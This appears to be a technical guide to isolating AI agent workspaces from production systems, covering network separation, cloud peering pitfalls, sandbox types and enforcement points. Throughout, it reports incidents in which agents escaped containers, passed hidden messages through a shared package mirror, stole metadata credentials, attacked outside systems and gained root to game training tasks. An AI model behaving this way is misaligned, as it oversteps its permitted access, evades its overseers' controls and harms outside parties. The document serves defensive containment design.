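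Dunagan and colleagues knew of no identity snowball attack on a large enterprise's internal network when they wrote. A later white paper from SpecterOps (2025) describes one by a group known as Storm-0501, which started with stolen credentials, gained full control of a Windows domain and then got into the victim's cloud identity service. The company argues that products for managing accounts and permissions could not have prevented this, because they look at the access granted to each account and miss the chains of access between accounts. SpecterOps sells the alternative, so the claim deserves some caution, but Cline's case shows the same gap. A graph built only from accounts and permissions would also miss the cache that Cline's two jobs shared.

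### Prohibited transitions as tests

"The sandbox must not be able to reach production" is a sound aim, but nobody can check it, because it leaves open what counts as reaching and what the agent has to work with. A testable version names the starting point, the flaws to assume and the result that must not occur:

| Start | Assume | The agent must never |
|---|---|---|
| One sandbox and its credential | A flaw in any one other host | Hold the production database |
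| One sandbox and its credential | Control of the package mirror | Gain a credential that a production system accepts |
| One sandbox and its credential | No flaws at all | Alter content that another agent reads |

The original five-host network fails the first test, and so does the version with a separate mirror, because of the source-control server. The version without the deployment credential passes, as long as no application server installs anything the runner produces. Either separating the mirror or removing the credential is enough to pass the second test. OpenAI's research network would have failed the last test in May, because the message board on Artifactory worked without exploiting a flaw.

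MulVAL handles such statements as a query. The administrator lists which people may have which access to which data, everything else counts as forbidden, and the program searches for any forbidden access that an attacker could obtain. Ou and colleagues demonstrated it on a network where an attacker could take over a web server, then a file server, and then alter the programs that staff workstations ran from it. They moved the web pages onto the web server, blocked connections from the outer zone to the inner one, and ran the query again to confirm that the new design met the policy. *SPEAR* (2025) supports the same kind of what-if analysis, describing each attack by the conditions it needs and creates.

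The choice of assumed flaws matters more than the wording. Assuming one flaw is a weak test for a production database, because the agents in July used a new flaw in Artifactory and two more in Hugging Face's dataset processing. A designer can also assume that every host is exploitable. Credentials then offer no protection, and only the absence of a connection or content link protects a system. Few production databases would pass, because some host always has to connect to them, but the test shows how much of a design depends on software having no flaws.

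OpenAI's new rules for its research network prohibit high-risk workloads from having "direct or transitive" internet access, which is the right form for such a rule. Checking for transitive access requires computing chains of connections. The map can only show that the design complies, so live checks have to confirm that the running network does too.

### Errors in the map

Attack graph tools can miss paths that attackers find. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared the predictions of one such tool, MulVAL, with actual attacks. MulVAL worked from the output of a commercial vulnerability scanner. Two teams of security specialists spent two days attacking 199 virtual machines in eight fictitious organisations. They took full control of 34 of the 119 machines that MulVAL had ruled out (29%), but only 6 of the 80 that it had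 listed as open to attack (8%).

The 8% is hard to interpret, since a machine that nobody compromised in two days may still be vulnerable. The 29% is a clear failure, which Sommestad and Sandström traced to the input, because the scanner had missed the flaw that the attackers used on each of the 34 machines. Adding those flaws by hand corrected only 7 predictions, because MulVAL also assumed that exploiting a flaw over the network gives the attacker only an ordinary user's rights. With both errors fixed, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks.

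Chaining the flaws together therefore worked, but the list of flaws was incomplete. Those teams used only publicly known exploits, whereas the agents in July found new ones, which no scanner could have listed. This is why step 2 of the algorithm uses the designer's assumptions about what is exploitable. The resulting map includes many paths that nobody could use in practice. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws and counted any level of access as a success, the predictions covered all 40 machines the teams took, but also most of those they never took. Such overprediction is tolerable for designing containment but offers little help in deciding which flaw to patch first.

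Assumptions about who is trustworthy can go wrong in the same way. On one real network, MulVAL found four known flaws on the workstations, but only one broke the policy. The other three required a login, and the administrators trusted everyone with a login, so they patched only the first and avoided a reboot. An agent can already run commands in its workspace, so flaws that require a login are a risk from the start. The escape from Artifactory's container on 19 July used such a flaw.

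Inventories also go out of date. Dunagan and colleagues collected administrative rights by periodic scans, so recent changes could be missing, and a compromised machine could misreport who had rights on it. They said this had caused no problems, and administrators confirmed that the removed links had been real, but that check could not find links missing from the data. OpenAI observes that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, each of which seems harmless to the person making it. Recomputing the paths takes little enough processing to do at every change to a firewall rule, a stored credential or a build configuration. The resulting map would help an attacker break in, so it belongs on a system that no workspace can reach.

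The hardest links to map are those that nobody knew existed. Before May, a careful map of OpenAI's research network would have shown Artifactory delivering packages to the containers, but no links between containers. The agents later passed messages in the names of Artifactory's directories, a use that no inventory of package services would include. *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a TechRadar commentary by a manager at the security company Forescout, advises companies to assume that a capable agent will discover every reachable path that helps it. For a shared service, that means drawing content links in both directions between the service and everything that uses it, and removing a link only after someone has shown that the service cannot carry content in that direction.

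## Separating accounts, networks and routes

The surest way to keep an agent workspace from reaching a production system is to have no network route between them. A firewall rule that blocks a workspace from a production database leaves the route in place, so one wrong edit can restore access. If the two systems are on networks with no route between them, someone has to build a connection before a firewall rule can matter. The consultancy VirtusLab, in *Network isolation*, notes that an agent with no route to production cannot connect, whatever its instructions.

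That holds only for direct connections. OpenAI's test containers had no direct route to the internet either, but the agents got out through a service that both sides could reach. A designer therefore has to identify what the two sides still share.

### Five levels of separation

| Level | What the two sides still share | How that can rejoin them |
|---|---|---|
| Subnets in one virtual network | Routes, name resolution, and everything in the next row | Someone changes one firewall rule |
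| Separate virtual networks in one account | Administrators, usage limits, and everything in the next row | A credential for the account can change or connect both networks |
| Separate cloud accounts | Identity provider, central administration, logs, combined bill | One login or central administrator has rights in both accounts |
| Separate organisations with separate identity systems | Staff, laptops, suppliers, the internet | A person logs in to both, or one side uses a public service of the other |
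| Physical disconnection | Staff and the files they carry across | Someone opens a hostile file on the other side |

A virtual network, often called a VPC (virtual private cloud), is a private network that a cloud provider creates in software for one customer. Subnets are address ranges within it, and they do not necessarily isolate the machines in them. In Google Cloud, every virtual machine in a network has a route to every other, even across subnets, so only firewall rules block traffic between them. Microsoft Azure's default rules allow all traffic within the virtual network and all outbound traffic to the internet. Administrators cannot delete these rules but can override them with higher-priority ones. Removing a rule that allowed a connection does not close existing connections.

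Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers set traffic rules for each subnet. According to AWS's *Control subnet traffic with network access control lists*, these rules apply only when traffic enters or leaves a subnet, so they do not separate two workspaces inside the same one. They also cannot block requests to AWS's own name resolver, which translates names such as example.com into addresses. The resolver sends queries for outside names over the public internet from Amazon's addresses, so a workspace with no internet route can still send information out in the names it looks up. AWS offers a separate DNS firewall to filter these requests.

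Two virtual networks have no route between them until someone creates one. But if they are in the same account, an administrator's credential works on both. They also share the account's limits on resources and request rates, so a runaway agent could use up capacity that production needs. The practitioner blog cloudonaut lists what it takes to keep development and production apart within one account, including separate rules for the servers, storage, database and load balancer. Separate accounts cannot use each other's resources by default.

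AWS recommends separate accounts for production and non-production systems. It describes sandbox accounts as typically disconnected from a company's internal services and data, which lets developers experiment more freely. Sandbox accounts are therefore a better model for an agent workspace than development accounts, which usually have limited access to those services.

Companies still tend to manage separate accounts together. AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* describes accounts as a security boundary but also recommends centralised administration and auditing. Combined billing does not create a network connection between accounts, but in AWS the account that receives the bill also manages the organisation and can set policies for the others. A central log store receives data from separate accounts, so a flaw in the software that reads it can connect them. A single identity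 provider, which confirms who staff are, can give an intruder access to every account that relies on it. Shared systems for managing secrets, cloud permissions or automated builds, such as those for which OpenAI's agents obtained tokens on 19 July, carry the same risk.

Using separate organisations with separate identity systems means that no single administrator controls both sides. This separation did not prevent the July intrusion. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already separate companies with separate accounts and staff, but their systems were both connected to the internet, and Hugging Face accepted uploads from the public. Within one company, the more likely weakness is an engineer whose laptop is logged in to both sides.

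### A reference layout

The following layout has five zones:

- **Agent workspaces** hold the agents, each in its own segment.
- **Supporting services** are a package mirror, a source-control server for the agents' working copies, and a gateway that passes requests to the language model.
- **Testing** holds machines that build and run the agents' code, along with stand-ins for production services.
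- **Production** holds the application and its database, and has its own package mirror and build runner.
- **Administration** holds the administrators' workstations, the tools for managing the cloud, and the machines on which people review code.

The matrix shows which zone may open a connection to which, and why. The supporting services and the production mirror also need some outbound internet access, which the matrix leaves out.

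| Opened from | To workspaces | To supporting services | To testing | To production | To administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspaces | Refuse | Get packages, propose code, call the model | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Supporting services | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Testing | Refuse | Fetch code and packages, return results | Use stand-in services | Refuse | Refuse |
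| Production | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Build and run the application, query the database | Refuse |
| Administration | Start and stop workspaces, read logs | Maintain services, fetch proposed code, read logs | Maintain machines, read logs | Deploy approved code, maintain systems, read logs | Pass approved code from review to deployment |

The agent workspaces, supporting services and testing can each have their own account. Production and administration need accounts that the agents' side cannot use, and administrators should use different logins for the two sides. AWS's *Basic organization* has a similar layout, with disconnected sandbox accounts and separate accounts for a workload's production, testing and development.

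Running the reachability algorithm on this matrix shows that an agent controls the testing zone without exploiting a software flaw, because the machines there run its code. The testing zone should therefore hold no credentials or connections that would be unsafe in a workspace. The agent can also take over a supporting service that has a flaw, but no rule allows a connection from there to production or administration.

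Content still crosses from the agents' side when administrators read its logs and reviewers fetch the code that agents propose. Some link has to stay, because the agents' work is useless if it can never reach production. The layout limits that link to one reviewed crossing. Reviewers approve a fixed copy, and the same copy goes to production, so an agent gains nothing by altering the original after approval.

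Even so, a single flaw in the review machine could let an agent pass off hostile code as approved. The layout would then fail the earlier test, which assumes a flaw in any one other host. If two independent review systems must approve the code and production checks both approvals, an agent would need to exploit two flaws to use this route. The machines that read the agents' logs should also have no route to production.

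VirtusLab's layout is looser and lets agents connect to staging, a copy of production used for testing. VirtusLab warns that staging and production often share address ranges, so a rule that allows one by address can also allow the other. It recommends rules based on host names instead. Putting staging on a separate network avoids the problem, as long as staging does not use production's database or logins.

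### Peering and transit gateways

Companies often add connections between networks they have separated. Network peering joins two virtual networks so that machines on each can reach the other's private addresses. According to AWS's *VPC peering*, peering provides full two-way connectivity and works between accounts, so separating accounts does not prevent it.

AWS and Google Cloud handle routes between peered networks differently. According to AWS's *How VPC peering connections work*, both owners must accept the connection and add routes by hand, and they may also have to change their firewall rules. Google Cloud automatically exchanges the routes to all subnets with private IPv4 addresses, and administrators can't turn this off or choose individual subnets, according to its *VPC Network Peering*. Google Cloud still blocks inbound traffic unless a firewall rule allows it.

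Azure's default is the riskiest of the three for this purpose. Its built-in rule accepts traffic from anything labelled "VirtualNetwork". On Microsoft's forum, Baumgarten quotes a definition of the label that includes peered networks and connected on-premises networks. So if an administrator peers a workspace network with production, production's default rules accept traffic from the workspaces.

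Adding a custom route can also widen the same label. In a forum post, *Issue with VirtualNetwork service tag when using UDR for routing*, a user reports adding a route that sent all outbound traffic through a firewall. The label then covered every address, so the inbound rule allowing traffic within the virtual network matched first and the default refusal no longer applied. This is one user's report, but it fits the label's definition, which includes the addresses in custom routes.

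Peering is not transitive in AWS or Google Cloud. If a services network is peered with both the workspaces and production, the workspaces cannot send traffic through it to production. This restriction applies only to routing, so an agent that takes over a machine in the services network can still open a new connection from there to production.

The providers also differ in what an agent can reach through a peered network. In AWS, the agent's network cannot use its peer's VPN or internet gateway. In Google Cloud, it can reach an office network through its peer's VPN if administrators on both sides turn on the exchange of custom routes and the office network has a route back.

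AWS and Google Cloud do not allow peering between networks whose address ranges overlap. A designer can give the workspace network the same range as production so that nobody can peer the two by accident. The overlap would not prevent a private link to a single service, and it would make a legitimate connection harder to add later.

A transit gateway is a central router that connects many networks. In AWS, networks attached with the default settings share one route table and can reach each other. Attaching a workspace network for a purpose such as reaching a package mirror can therefore also give it a route to production. Administrators can prevent this by assigning development and production networks to different route tables.

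AWS's examples need care when the networks hold agents. One keeps three virtual networks apart by omitting the routes between them, but gives each a route to a VPN connection that leads to the company's premises. This design would separate agent workspaces from each other but connect them all to the corporate network. Another example adds a shared-services network that can reach, and be reached from, every isolated network. Artifactory held that position in OpenAI's research network, so a designer should map such a service as a host that an agent can control.

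### Private links, IPv6 and metadata addresses

A private service link makes one service available inside a virtual network without fully connecting the two networks. This is much narrower than peering, but the service may give access to more than the designer intended. In AWS, the default policy on the link's endpoint grants full access to the service behind it. If a workspace has a private link to cloud storage for reading test files, an agent that finds a production storage credential may be able to use it over the same link, even without internet access. A tighter endpoint policy can limit the link to the identities and actions the task needs.

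As part of its response on 20 July, OpenAI deleted the private links between its research containers and WebCache, a service that gives some workloads controlled access to internet content. OpenAI's new rules classify private links, shared services and cloud infrastructure as possible indirect paths.

IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, can create a second route alongside an IPv4 route that an administrator has closed. A rule or route for an IPv4 range cannot match an IPv6 address, so if an administrator blocks production's IPv4 addresses on a transit gateway, which can route both kinds, the block does not cover production's IPv6 addresses. AWS and Google Cloud carry IPv6 traffic over a peering connection only if administrators enable it, so the risk usually comes from turning it on later. The workspace network should either have no IPv6 or repeat every restriction for both systems.

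Cloud machines also have a metadata service, usually at the address 169.254.169.254, where a program can look up details about the machine it is running on, which may include temporary credentials for the machine's cloud identity. The program that OpenAI's agents installed on Hugging Face's workers collected credentials this way. AWS's subnet rules cannot block the metadata service, so administrators have to restrict it in the machine's own settings. Azure exempts its equivalent from network rules by default, but administrators can block it with a rule that names the service.

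The cloud provider supplies a metadata service to the workspace machine wherever it runs, so moving the workspace to another network or account does not remove the service. The separation can still limit what a stolen credential can access, but it is safer to give the machine no cloud identity, so that the service has no such credential to return.

### Stand-ins for production services

Strict separation can make tests fail, since much software needs a database, a payment service or a login system. Synthetic services solve this by imitating the real ones with invented data. An agent can then test a refund against a program that accepts the same requests as the payment service but moves no money. Each synthetic service needs its own credentials, which production must reject. A copy of the customer database is a poor substitute for invented data, because it gives the agent access to the data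 that the separation was meant to protect.

The stand-in also has to support everything the task asks for. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make it show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had root privileges, used them to gain root access itself and changed the time. Training rewarded such probing in this case and others.

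In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs. A flaw let the agent write files into the library's environment, and it copied the answer. Both cases are reasons to run stand-ins on separate machines and let the agent's code reach only the interface that the test needs. This is why the stand-ins are in the matrix's testing zone, but they also need a boundary between them and the build machines there.

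Missing resources create a similar problem. OpenAI found that its models increasingly probed their environments during training, particularly when the expected tools or internet access were unavailable. It says that the scale of training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. A company that cuts a connection should therefore check which tasks depended on it and either provide a substitute or withdraw those tasks, because leaving them in place gives the agent a reason to look for a way around the separation.

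Stand-ins also drift from the services they imitate. To correct this, companies can run the same checks against both, using a job inside production to test the real service, and have a person carry the differences back to the testing zone. Some failures will still appear only in production, such as those caused by unusual customer records or heavy traffic. Companies can catch some of these by releasing a change to a small share of users first, without giving the agent access to production.

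Synthetic services may also lead an agent to treat everything it can reach as part of an exercise, a possibility AISI could not rule out in its July tests. This is a good reason not to combine such services with open internet access, because the agent may then act on real systems while believing they are fictional.

### The cost of separation and the case for disconnection

In the reference layout, the company runs and patches two package mirrors, its staff manage separate accounts and logins, and each change waits for review before it reaches production. The extra work and delay are easiest to justify for production and administrative systems, where a single breach can do the most damage. Giving every small internal tool its own account would take the same effort but protect much less.

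VirtusLab warns that developers may switch off network isolation if it breaks common tasks. It suggests starting with a generous list of permitted destinations and narrowing it, although it also recommends in the same guide starting by denying everything. A company can follow both recommendations by blocking access to production and administrative systems from the start and experimenting only with access to the services that agents need. Starting with open internet access is unsafe, since the agents in both the OpenAI and AISI cases acted against outsiders.

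Physical disconnection, often called an air gap, leaves no network link between the agents' machines and any other system. A company can do this only with hardware it controls, because in a public cloud the provider's management interface remains connected and an administrator can use it to add a route. The language model also has to run inside the disconnected network, which rules out models available only through a developer's online service, unless the developer is running the test. Other companies need an open-weight model, which they can download, and the hardware to run it.

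People still have to bring in packages and take out results. VirtusLab notes that an agent can write a configuration file that a trusted tool outside the sandbox later reads and acts on. A file carried out on a portable drive poses the same risk. The company should inspect results on a machine that has no production credentials, and prefer simple formats such as scores and plain text to programs.

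Disconnection makes the most sense for tests that ask a capable model, with its safeguards off, to attack systems. ExploitGym was such a test, and the agents found new flaws in Artifactory faster than OpenAI could close them. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving sandboxed agents access to a caching proxy was unnecessary. OpenAI says it used package mirrors because some tasks needed to install software, and because mirrors reduced direct external access and improved reliability. For a fixed set of tasks, OpenAI could have tried to load the required packages in advance. This would have taken careful preparation, because any missing package would have made a task impossible.

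After the intrusion, OpenAI initially denied all outbound access from the research containers, then removed Artifactory from that environment. These changes disconnected the containers through configuration, which is cheaper than an air gap and keeps the cloud's computing power available. This approach is reasonable if the company can show that no workload can change the configuration. An air gap is worth the extra cost when an escape would be so severe that the company does not want to rely on that proof.

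An air gap is usually a poor choice for an everyday coding agent. The agent's changes have to reach the company's code many times a day, and staff who carry files across that often are likely to stop inspecting them closely. If the workspace is instead in a separate account with one reviewed route for its code, the company can monitor that route and limit what passes through it.

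## Enforcing network rules outside the agent's machine

The security of a reviewed route between two accounts depends on the component that blocks all other traffic between them. If that component runs on the agent's own machine, an agent that takes over the machine can switch it off. The component therefore has to be one that the agent cannot alter even with full control of its machine, and designers should assume that the agent will get that control. OpenAI's block on direct outbound connections met this requirement, which is why it held on 9 July.

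Many agent products don't meet this standard. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined four popular personal agents, all of which enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text. Anything that hijacks that code can therefore also override the permissions. Anthropic describes a stricter aim of using process sandboxes, virtual machines and outbound controls to set a hard boundary on what an agent can reach.

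### One connection attempt, six enforcement points

Suppose an agent runs in a container, inside a microVM, on a host in a Kubernetes cluster in a public cloud. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and network traffic. The agent tries to connect to the production database. The attempt passes up to six points where a rule can apply:

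| Enforcement point | Effect on the connection | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Process settings | Tell programs to send traffic through a filtering proxy | Any program that ignores the settings |
| Container | The kernel filters the container's traffic | Network-administration rights inside the container, or a kernel flaw |
| MicroVM boundary | Leaves traffic no way out except through the host | A flaw in the software that runs the microVM |
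| Host | Filters traffic as it leaves the microVM | Root on the host |
| Cluster network | Checks which workloads may connect to each other | Root on the host that applies the rule, or a credential that can edit it |
| Cloud firewall | Filters traffic outside the customer's machines | A cloud credential that can edit the firewall |

Process settings are the weakest because the agent's own programs choose whether to obey them. The agent can get past them without compromising anything.

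The kernel applies the container's filter, so even root inside the container cannot remove it without permission to administer the network. But in this example the kernel runs inside the microVM, so it is part of the agent's machine, and an agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel controls the filter too.

The microVM boundary is the earliest point where network rules still hold if the agent tampers with its kernel. In this setup, the microVM has no physical network card, so the agent can only send its traffic to a virtual card, and software on the host controls what happens to that traffic. To change the host's filter, the agent would have to break out of the microVM and then gain root on the host.

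Network software usually applies the cluster's rules in the kernel of each host, so an agent with root on its host can defeat both the host's filter and the cluster's outbound rule. An inbound rule on the database's host would still apply, although the agent might get past it by using the address of another workload on its own host.

The cloud firewall stays in place even if the agent controls the host, because the provider runs it outside the host. Its weak point is the control plane, where anyone with the right permissions can change the rules. In many clusters, it also applies the same rules to everything on a host, so it cannot restrict the agent more than the other workloads there. Agent workspaces should therefore run on separate hosts, where the firewall can be as strict as the agents' tasks allow.

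All six points let the agent connect to the services its task needs, so an indirect path through one of those services remains open.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

The choice of sandbox determines how much work it takes to get from the agent's process to the host.

| Sandbox | Kernel that serves the agent's code | What an escape requires | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | A flaw in the host's kernel, or a configuration error | Shares that kernel with other workloads |
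| gVisor | A substitute that runs as an ordinary program | A flaw in gVisor or in the part of the host's kernel it still uses | Slows programs that call the kernel often |
| MicroVM (Firecracker, Kata) | Its own | A flaw in the virtual machine software | Needs physical servers or nested virtualization |
| Confidential virtual machine | Its own, in memory the host cannot read | Broadly the same as for a microVM | Needs special processors |

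*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends gVisor or Kata for code that agents write, because a single kernel flaw is enough to escape from an ordinary container. Kata puts each Kubernetes pod in a lightweight virtual machine that operators can manage much like a container, and Firecracker runs microVMs. To use either, a company that rents virtual machines instead of whole servers needs nested virtualization, which means running one virtual machine inside another.

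The case for a separate kernel is strongest when several defences depend on the same one. Nvidia's OpenShell, a program that confines agents, restricts file access with the Linux feature Landlock, limits the requests programs can make to the kernel with another feature, seccomp, and sends network traffic through a proxy. Red Hat's *Layered sandboxing AI agents OpenShift and OpenShell* (2026) reports that this arrangement kept secrets inside the sandbox during testing. But all three mechanisms depend on the kernel, so a single flaw that lets an attacker corrupt kernel memory can defeat them all. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) includes a configuration that runs OpenShell inside a Kata microVM, which adds a boundary that the agent's kernel does not control.

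*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that microVMs can start fast enough to give each task its own, contrary to what companies often assume. It compares Amazon's container-based service, also called Sandman, with CubeSandbox, which restores microVMs from saved snapshots. CubeSandbox typically restored a small microVM in 0.08 seconds, while Sandman took 2.18 seconds to create a larger container. But when clients requested about 10,000 sandboxes at once, CubeSandbox delivered about nine in ten at best, while Sandman delivered all of them. Yan and colleagues say their CubeSandbox installation may have been poorly tuned, so the failures are weak evidence against microVMs in general.

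Amazon still chose ordinary containers for Sandman because microVMs would have needed physical servers or nested virtualization, and gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman uses to block outbound traffic. A company that changes sandboxes should retest its network rules, because a filter may not work inside a stronger sandbox.

MicroVMs can fail too. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of agents escaping from both containers and virtual machines, as well as an October 2026 report in which OpenAI describes several escapes from different sandboxes during training. A microVM makes escape harder, but the network rules outside it should be designed for an eventual escape.

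### Airlock's separate machine for enforcement

A confidential virtual machine protects its contents from the host but does little by itself to confine an agent running inside it. Airlock puts the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the software that enforces the network rules in another. The hardware and its firmware isolate the two machines from each other and from the host.

The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It has two virtual devices, one for network connections and one for files, and the enforcement machine serves both. When the agent tries to open a connection:

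1. A small program in the agent's machine intercepts the attempt and passes it to the enforcement machine.
2. The enforcement machine checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy.
3. If the policy allows the request, the enforcement machine opens the connection through its own network card and relays the data.

Airlock's security does not depend on the program in step 1, which is there for convenience. An agent that takes over its kernel can replace the program or forge requests, but the enforcement machine still checks each request. That machine also keeps the real credentials. The firmware provides signed evidence of how each machine started and of the links between them, so a third party can check that the expected enforcement software is in place.

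This is better than putting the enforcement software in the agent's own microVM, where one kernel flaw would expose both. But Airlock's guarantees depend on the hardware, the firmware and the whole enforcement machine remaining sound. They don't cover physical attacks, denial of service or misuse of services that the policy permits. If an agent finds a way onto the network that bypasses the enforcement machine, the only remaining guarantee is that the agent won't have the user's credentials. A company using Airlock would still want a cloud or network firewall around the host.

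Abdollahi and colleagues measured the overhead of the second machine by running 12 agent tasks six times each with and without it. The setup without it ran OpenShell in a single confidential virtual machine.

| Measurement | One machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Local processing per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Throughput between agent and enforcement software | Baseline | 51–70% lower | −51% to −70% |

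The large fall in throughput had little effect on the tasks because the agents spent over 70% of their time waiting for the language model. A job that moves large files would slow down more. Most file operations slowed by 14% or less, but programs that force every small write to disk had 35% lower throughput.

The 7% figure is rough because agents took different numbers of steps from run to run, and the disk-heavy tasks even finished 4% faster with Airlock. No commercial processor with the required Arm hardware was available, so the tests ran on a development board that emulated it. Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overheads on real hardware, but these tests can't confirm that.

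Airlock can also keep a log in a separate cloud ledger, where an agent cannot alter past entries even if it later compromises the enforcement machine. Each new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has recorded it, which adds about a quarter of a second per connection and brought the mean task time to 95.0 seconds. This delay is reasonable where investigators may need to reconstruct what an agent did.

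### Kubernetes network policies

Most companies with a Kubernetes cluster will start with its built-in network policies. By default, any pod can connect to any other. A network policy selects a group of pods and lists the connections they may open or receive. A default-deny policy selects every pod in its namespace, the named part of the cluster to which the policy belongs, and allows no connections. Administrators then add policies that allow the connections the work requires.

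These policies can only add permissions. If one policy allows a workspace to reach the package mirror and another allows it to reach every address, the workspace can reach every address. A reviewer therefore cannot confirm that a connection is blocked by reading a single policy.

Kubernetes stores network policies but leaves enforcement to a network plugin, the software that connects pods to each other. If the plugin doesn't support network policies, as some don't, Kubernetes accepts a default-deny policy without reporting an error and the pods remain open. Sandman had a similar fault that let pods labelled as having no outbound access reach the internet. The only reliable check is to attempt a forbidden connection from inside a workspace.

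Standard policies identify outside systems by address. This works well for a database with a fixed address but poorly for a language-model service, whose addresses change. The agent may lose access when they do, which tempts administrators to permit a very wide range of addresses. Plugins such as Cilium accept domain names instead. They observe the answers to the pod's name lookups and permit the addresses returned for approved names. Name rules are easier to maintain, but many websites share addresses, so permitting one site can open a connection to others. Distinguishing between sites that share an address requires a proxy that examines the request.

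Podala Narasimha combines these parts in a reference architecture for agents that operate Kubernetes clusters. It denies all inbound and outbound connections for agents and sandboxes by default, then allows each agent to reach only the cluster's name resolver, a gateway for its tools and one language-model service. The sandbox that runs the agent's code normally gets no outside access. The agent has no route to the Kubernetes control plane and must make any changes through tool servers behind the gateway.

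If an agent still reaches the control plane with a stolen token, the sample rule makes the control plane refuse the agent's changes to workloads in the administrative namespaces and in the agents' own namespace. This applies the same principle to permissions, because the agent doesn't run the component that refuses the changes. However, the sample covers only two kinds of workload and does not mention network policies. A company would have to extend the rule, or withhold permission to edit those policies, to stop an agent from loosening its own network rules.

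Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, presents this as a design and reports no measurements of attack success or overhead. The evaluation is four attack scenarios worked through on paper and a table matching threats to controls. The architecture trusts the control plane and each host's kernel, so it does not contain an agent that gains root on a host. A firewall outside the cluster would have to cover that case.

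### The cost of Sandman's network guards

Sandman shows the overhead such rules add under heavy use. Amazon built it for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Every attempt needs a sandbox, and in two weeks of October 2026, Sandman created 3.13 million of them for 122 training runs.

Sandman places its rules in each pod, and the account it runs under has no permission to create network policies. Two setup containers with network-administration rights install the rules before the agent's container starts, and the agent's container cannot change them. The outbound guard blocks everything, including requests to the cloud metadata service, except replies and traffic within the pod. The inbound guard lets only the training system and the host connect to the program that runs commands in the sandbox.

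Amazon added the inbound protection after a test in which an unrelated pod ran commands in sandboxes that already blocked outbound traffic. During training, one workload could have used this access to change the files that determine another's reward.

In tests that created one sandbox at a time, the median creation time was 2.2 seconds without the guards and 3.7 seconds with both. When Yan and colleagues requested 10,000 sandboxes at once with the inbound guard, all were usable after 308 seconds. In three runs without guards, delivery took 237 to 282 seconds. The guarded result comes from a single run, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the guard slows delivery.

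An extra second and a half is small compared with other delays. In separate measurements, creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds when the host first had to download the software image, and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. A company can also hide the delay by starting sandboxes before anyone asks for them. In Amazon's tests, this cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds, but reserved almost two and a half times as much processor time.

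The guards can also change whether software works. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference patches, the known solutions in a coding benchmark. Fifteen received different verdicts under different conditions, 11 of them when outbound traffic was blocked. Those 11 are only about 2% of the patches, but in training, a changed verdict can give a correct solution the wrong reward.

Sandman's rules do not fully meet the standard set out above. Model-written code runs as root in containers that share the host's kernel with other pods, so a kernel flaw could let that code remove the guards. Yan and colleagues do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. The guards are a low-overhead improvement on open pods, but a company that runs more dangerous agents should add a boundary outside the host.

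### OpenAI's redesign after July 2026

The plan that OpenAI published in August 2026 goes further. It requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which restrict the code's access to the host. Two layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and an independent one in the cluster's infrastructure, limit which internal and external systems each workload can reach.

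Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the limits on outbound traffic. Other controls aim to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries or creating new paths out, such as the public load balancers that agents created on 19 July. To prevent a repeat, permission to create these connections must be limited to an identity that nothing in the cluster can use.

OpenAI says it aims to leave few if any paths out of a cluster even if agents compromise all of it. This is demanding because an agent with full control of the cluster could change any rule that the cluster's own software enforces. Only gateways and firewalls outside the cluster would still restrict the agent, and only if they are administered separately.

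The plan also involves isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that workloads can still reach. Without this step, the two network layers would have made little difference in July, because both would have allowed connections to Artifactory. OpenAI described much of the work as still in progress, so the plan is evidence of what the company thinks went wrong, but not yet evidence that the new design works.

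### When two layers fail together

Adding a layer helps most if it fails for different reasons from the others. Engineers who study the reliability of safety equipment use a simple formula for this, called the beta-factor model. Let p be the probability that one layer fails, and let β be the share of those failures whose cause would disable both layers at once. The probability that both fail is then approximately:

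βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers shared causes, and the squared term covers both layers failing for separate reasons. With p = 0.05 and β = 0.10, shared causes contribute 0.5% and separate failures about 0.2%, for a total of about 0.7%. If the layers failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.05², or 0.25%.

| Number of layers | All fail, full independence | All fail, 10% common causes |
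|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| Three | 0.01% | 0.51% |

These inputs are illustrative, not measurements of real sandboxes. The last row assumes that the shared causes disable all three layers, so the risk cannot fall below the 0.5% from those causes, however many similar layers the company adds. Once a company has two layers, looking for what they share is usually better than adding another.

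In an agent network, layers of protection can fail together because they share a kernel, as OpenShell's three mechanisms do in a single container. They can also fail together if one administrator's credential can edit both the cluster's rules and the cloud firewall, or if staff configure both from the same faulty template. Two strict firewalls will both let the agent through if they allow the same vulnerable mirror. A designer can check for these shared causes by identifying, for each pair of layers, a single event that would disable both.

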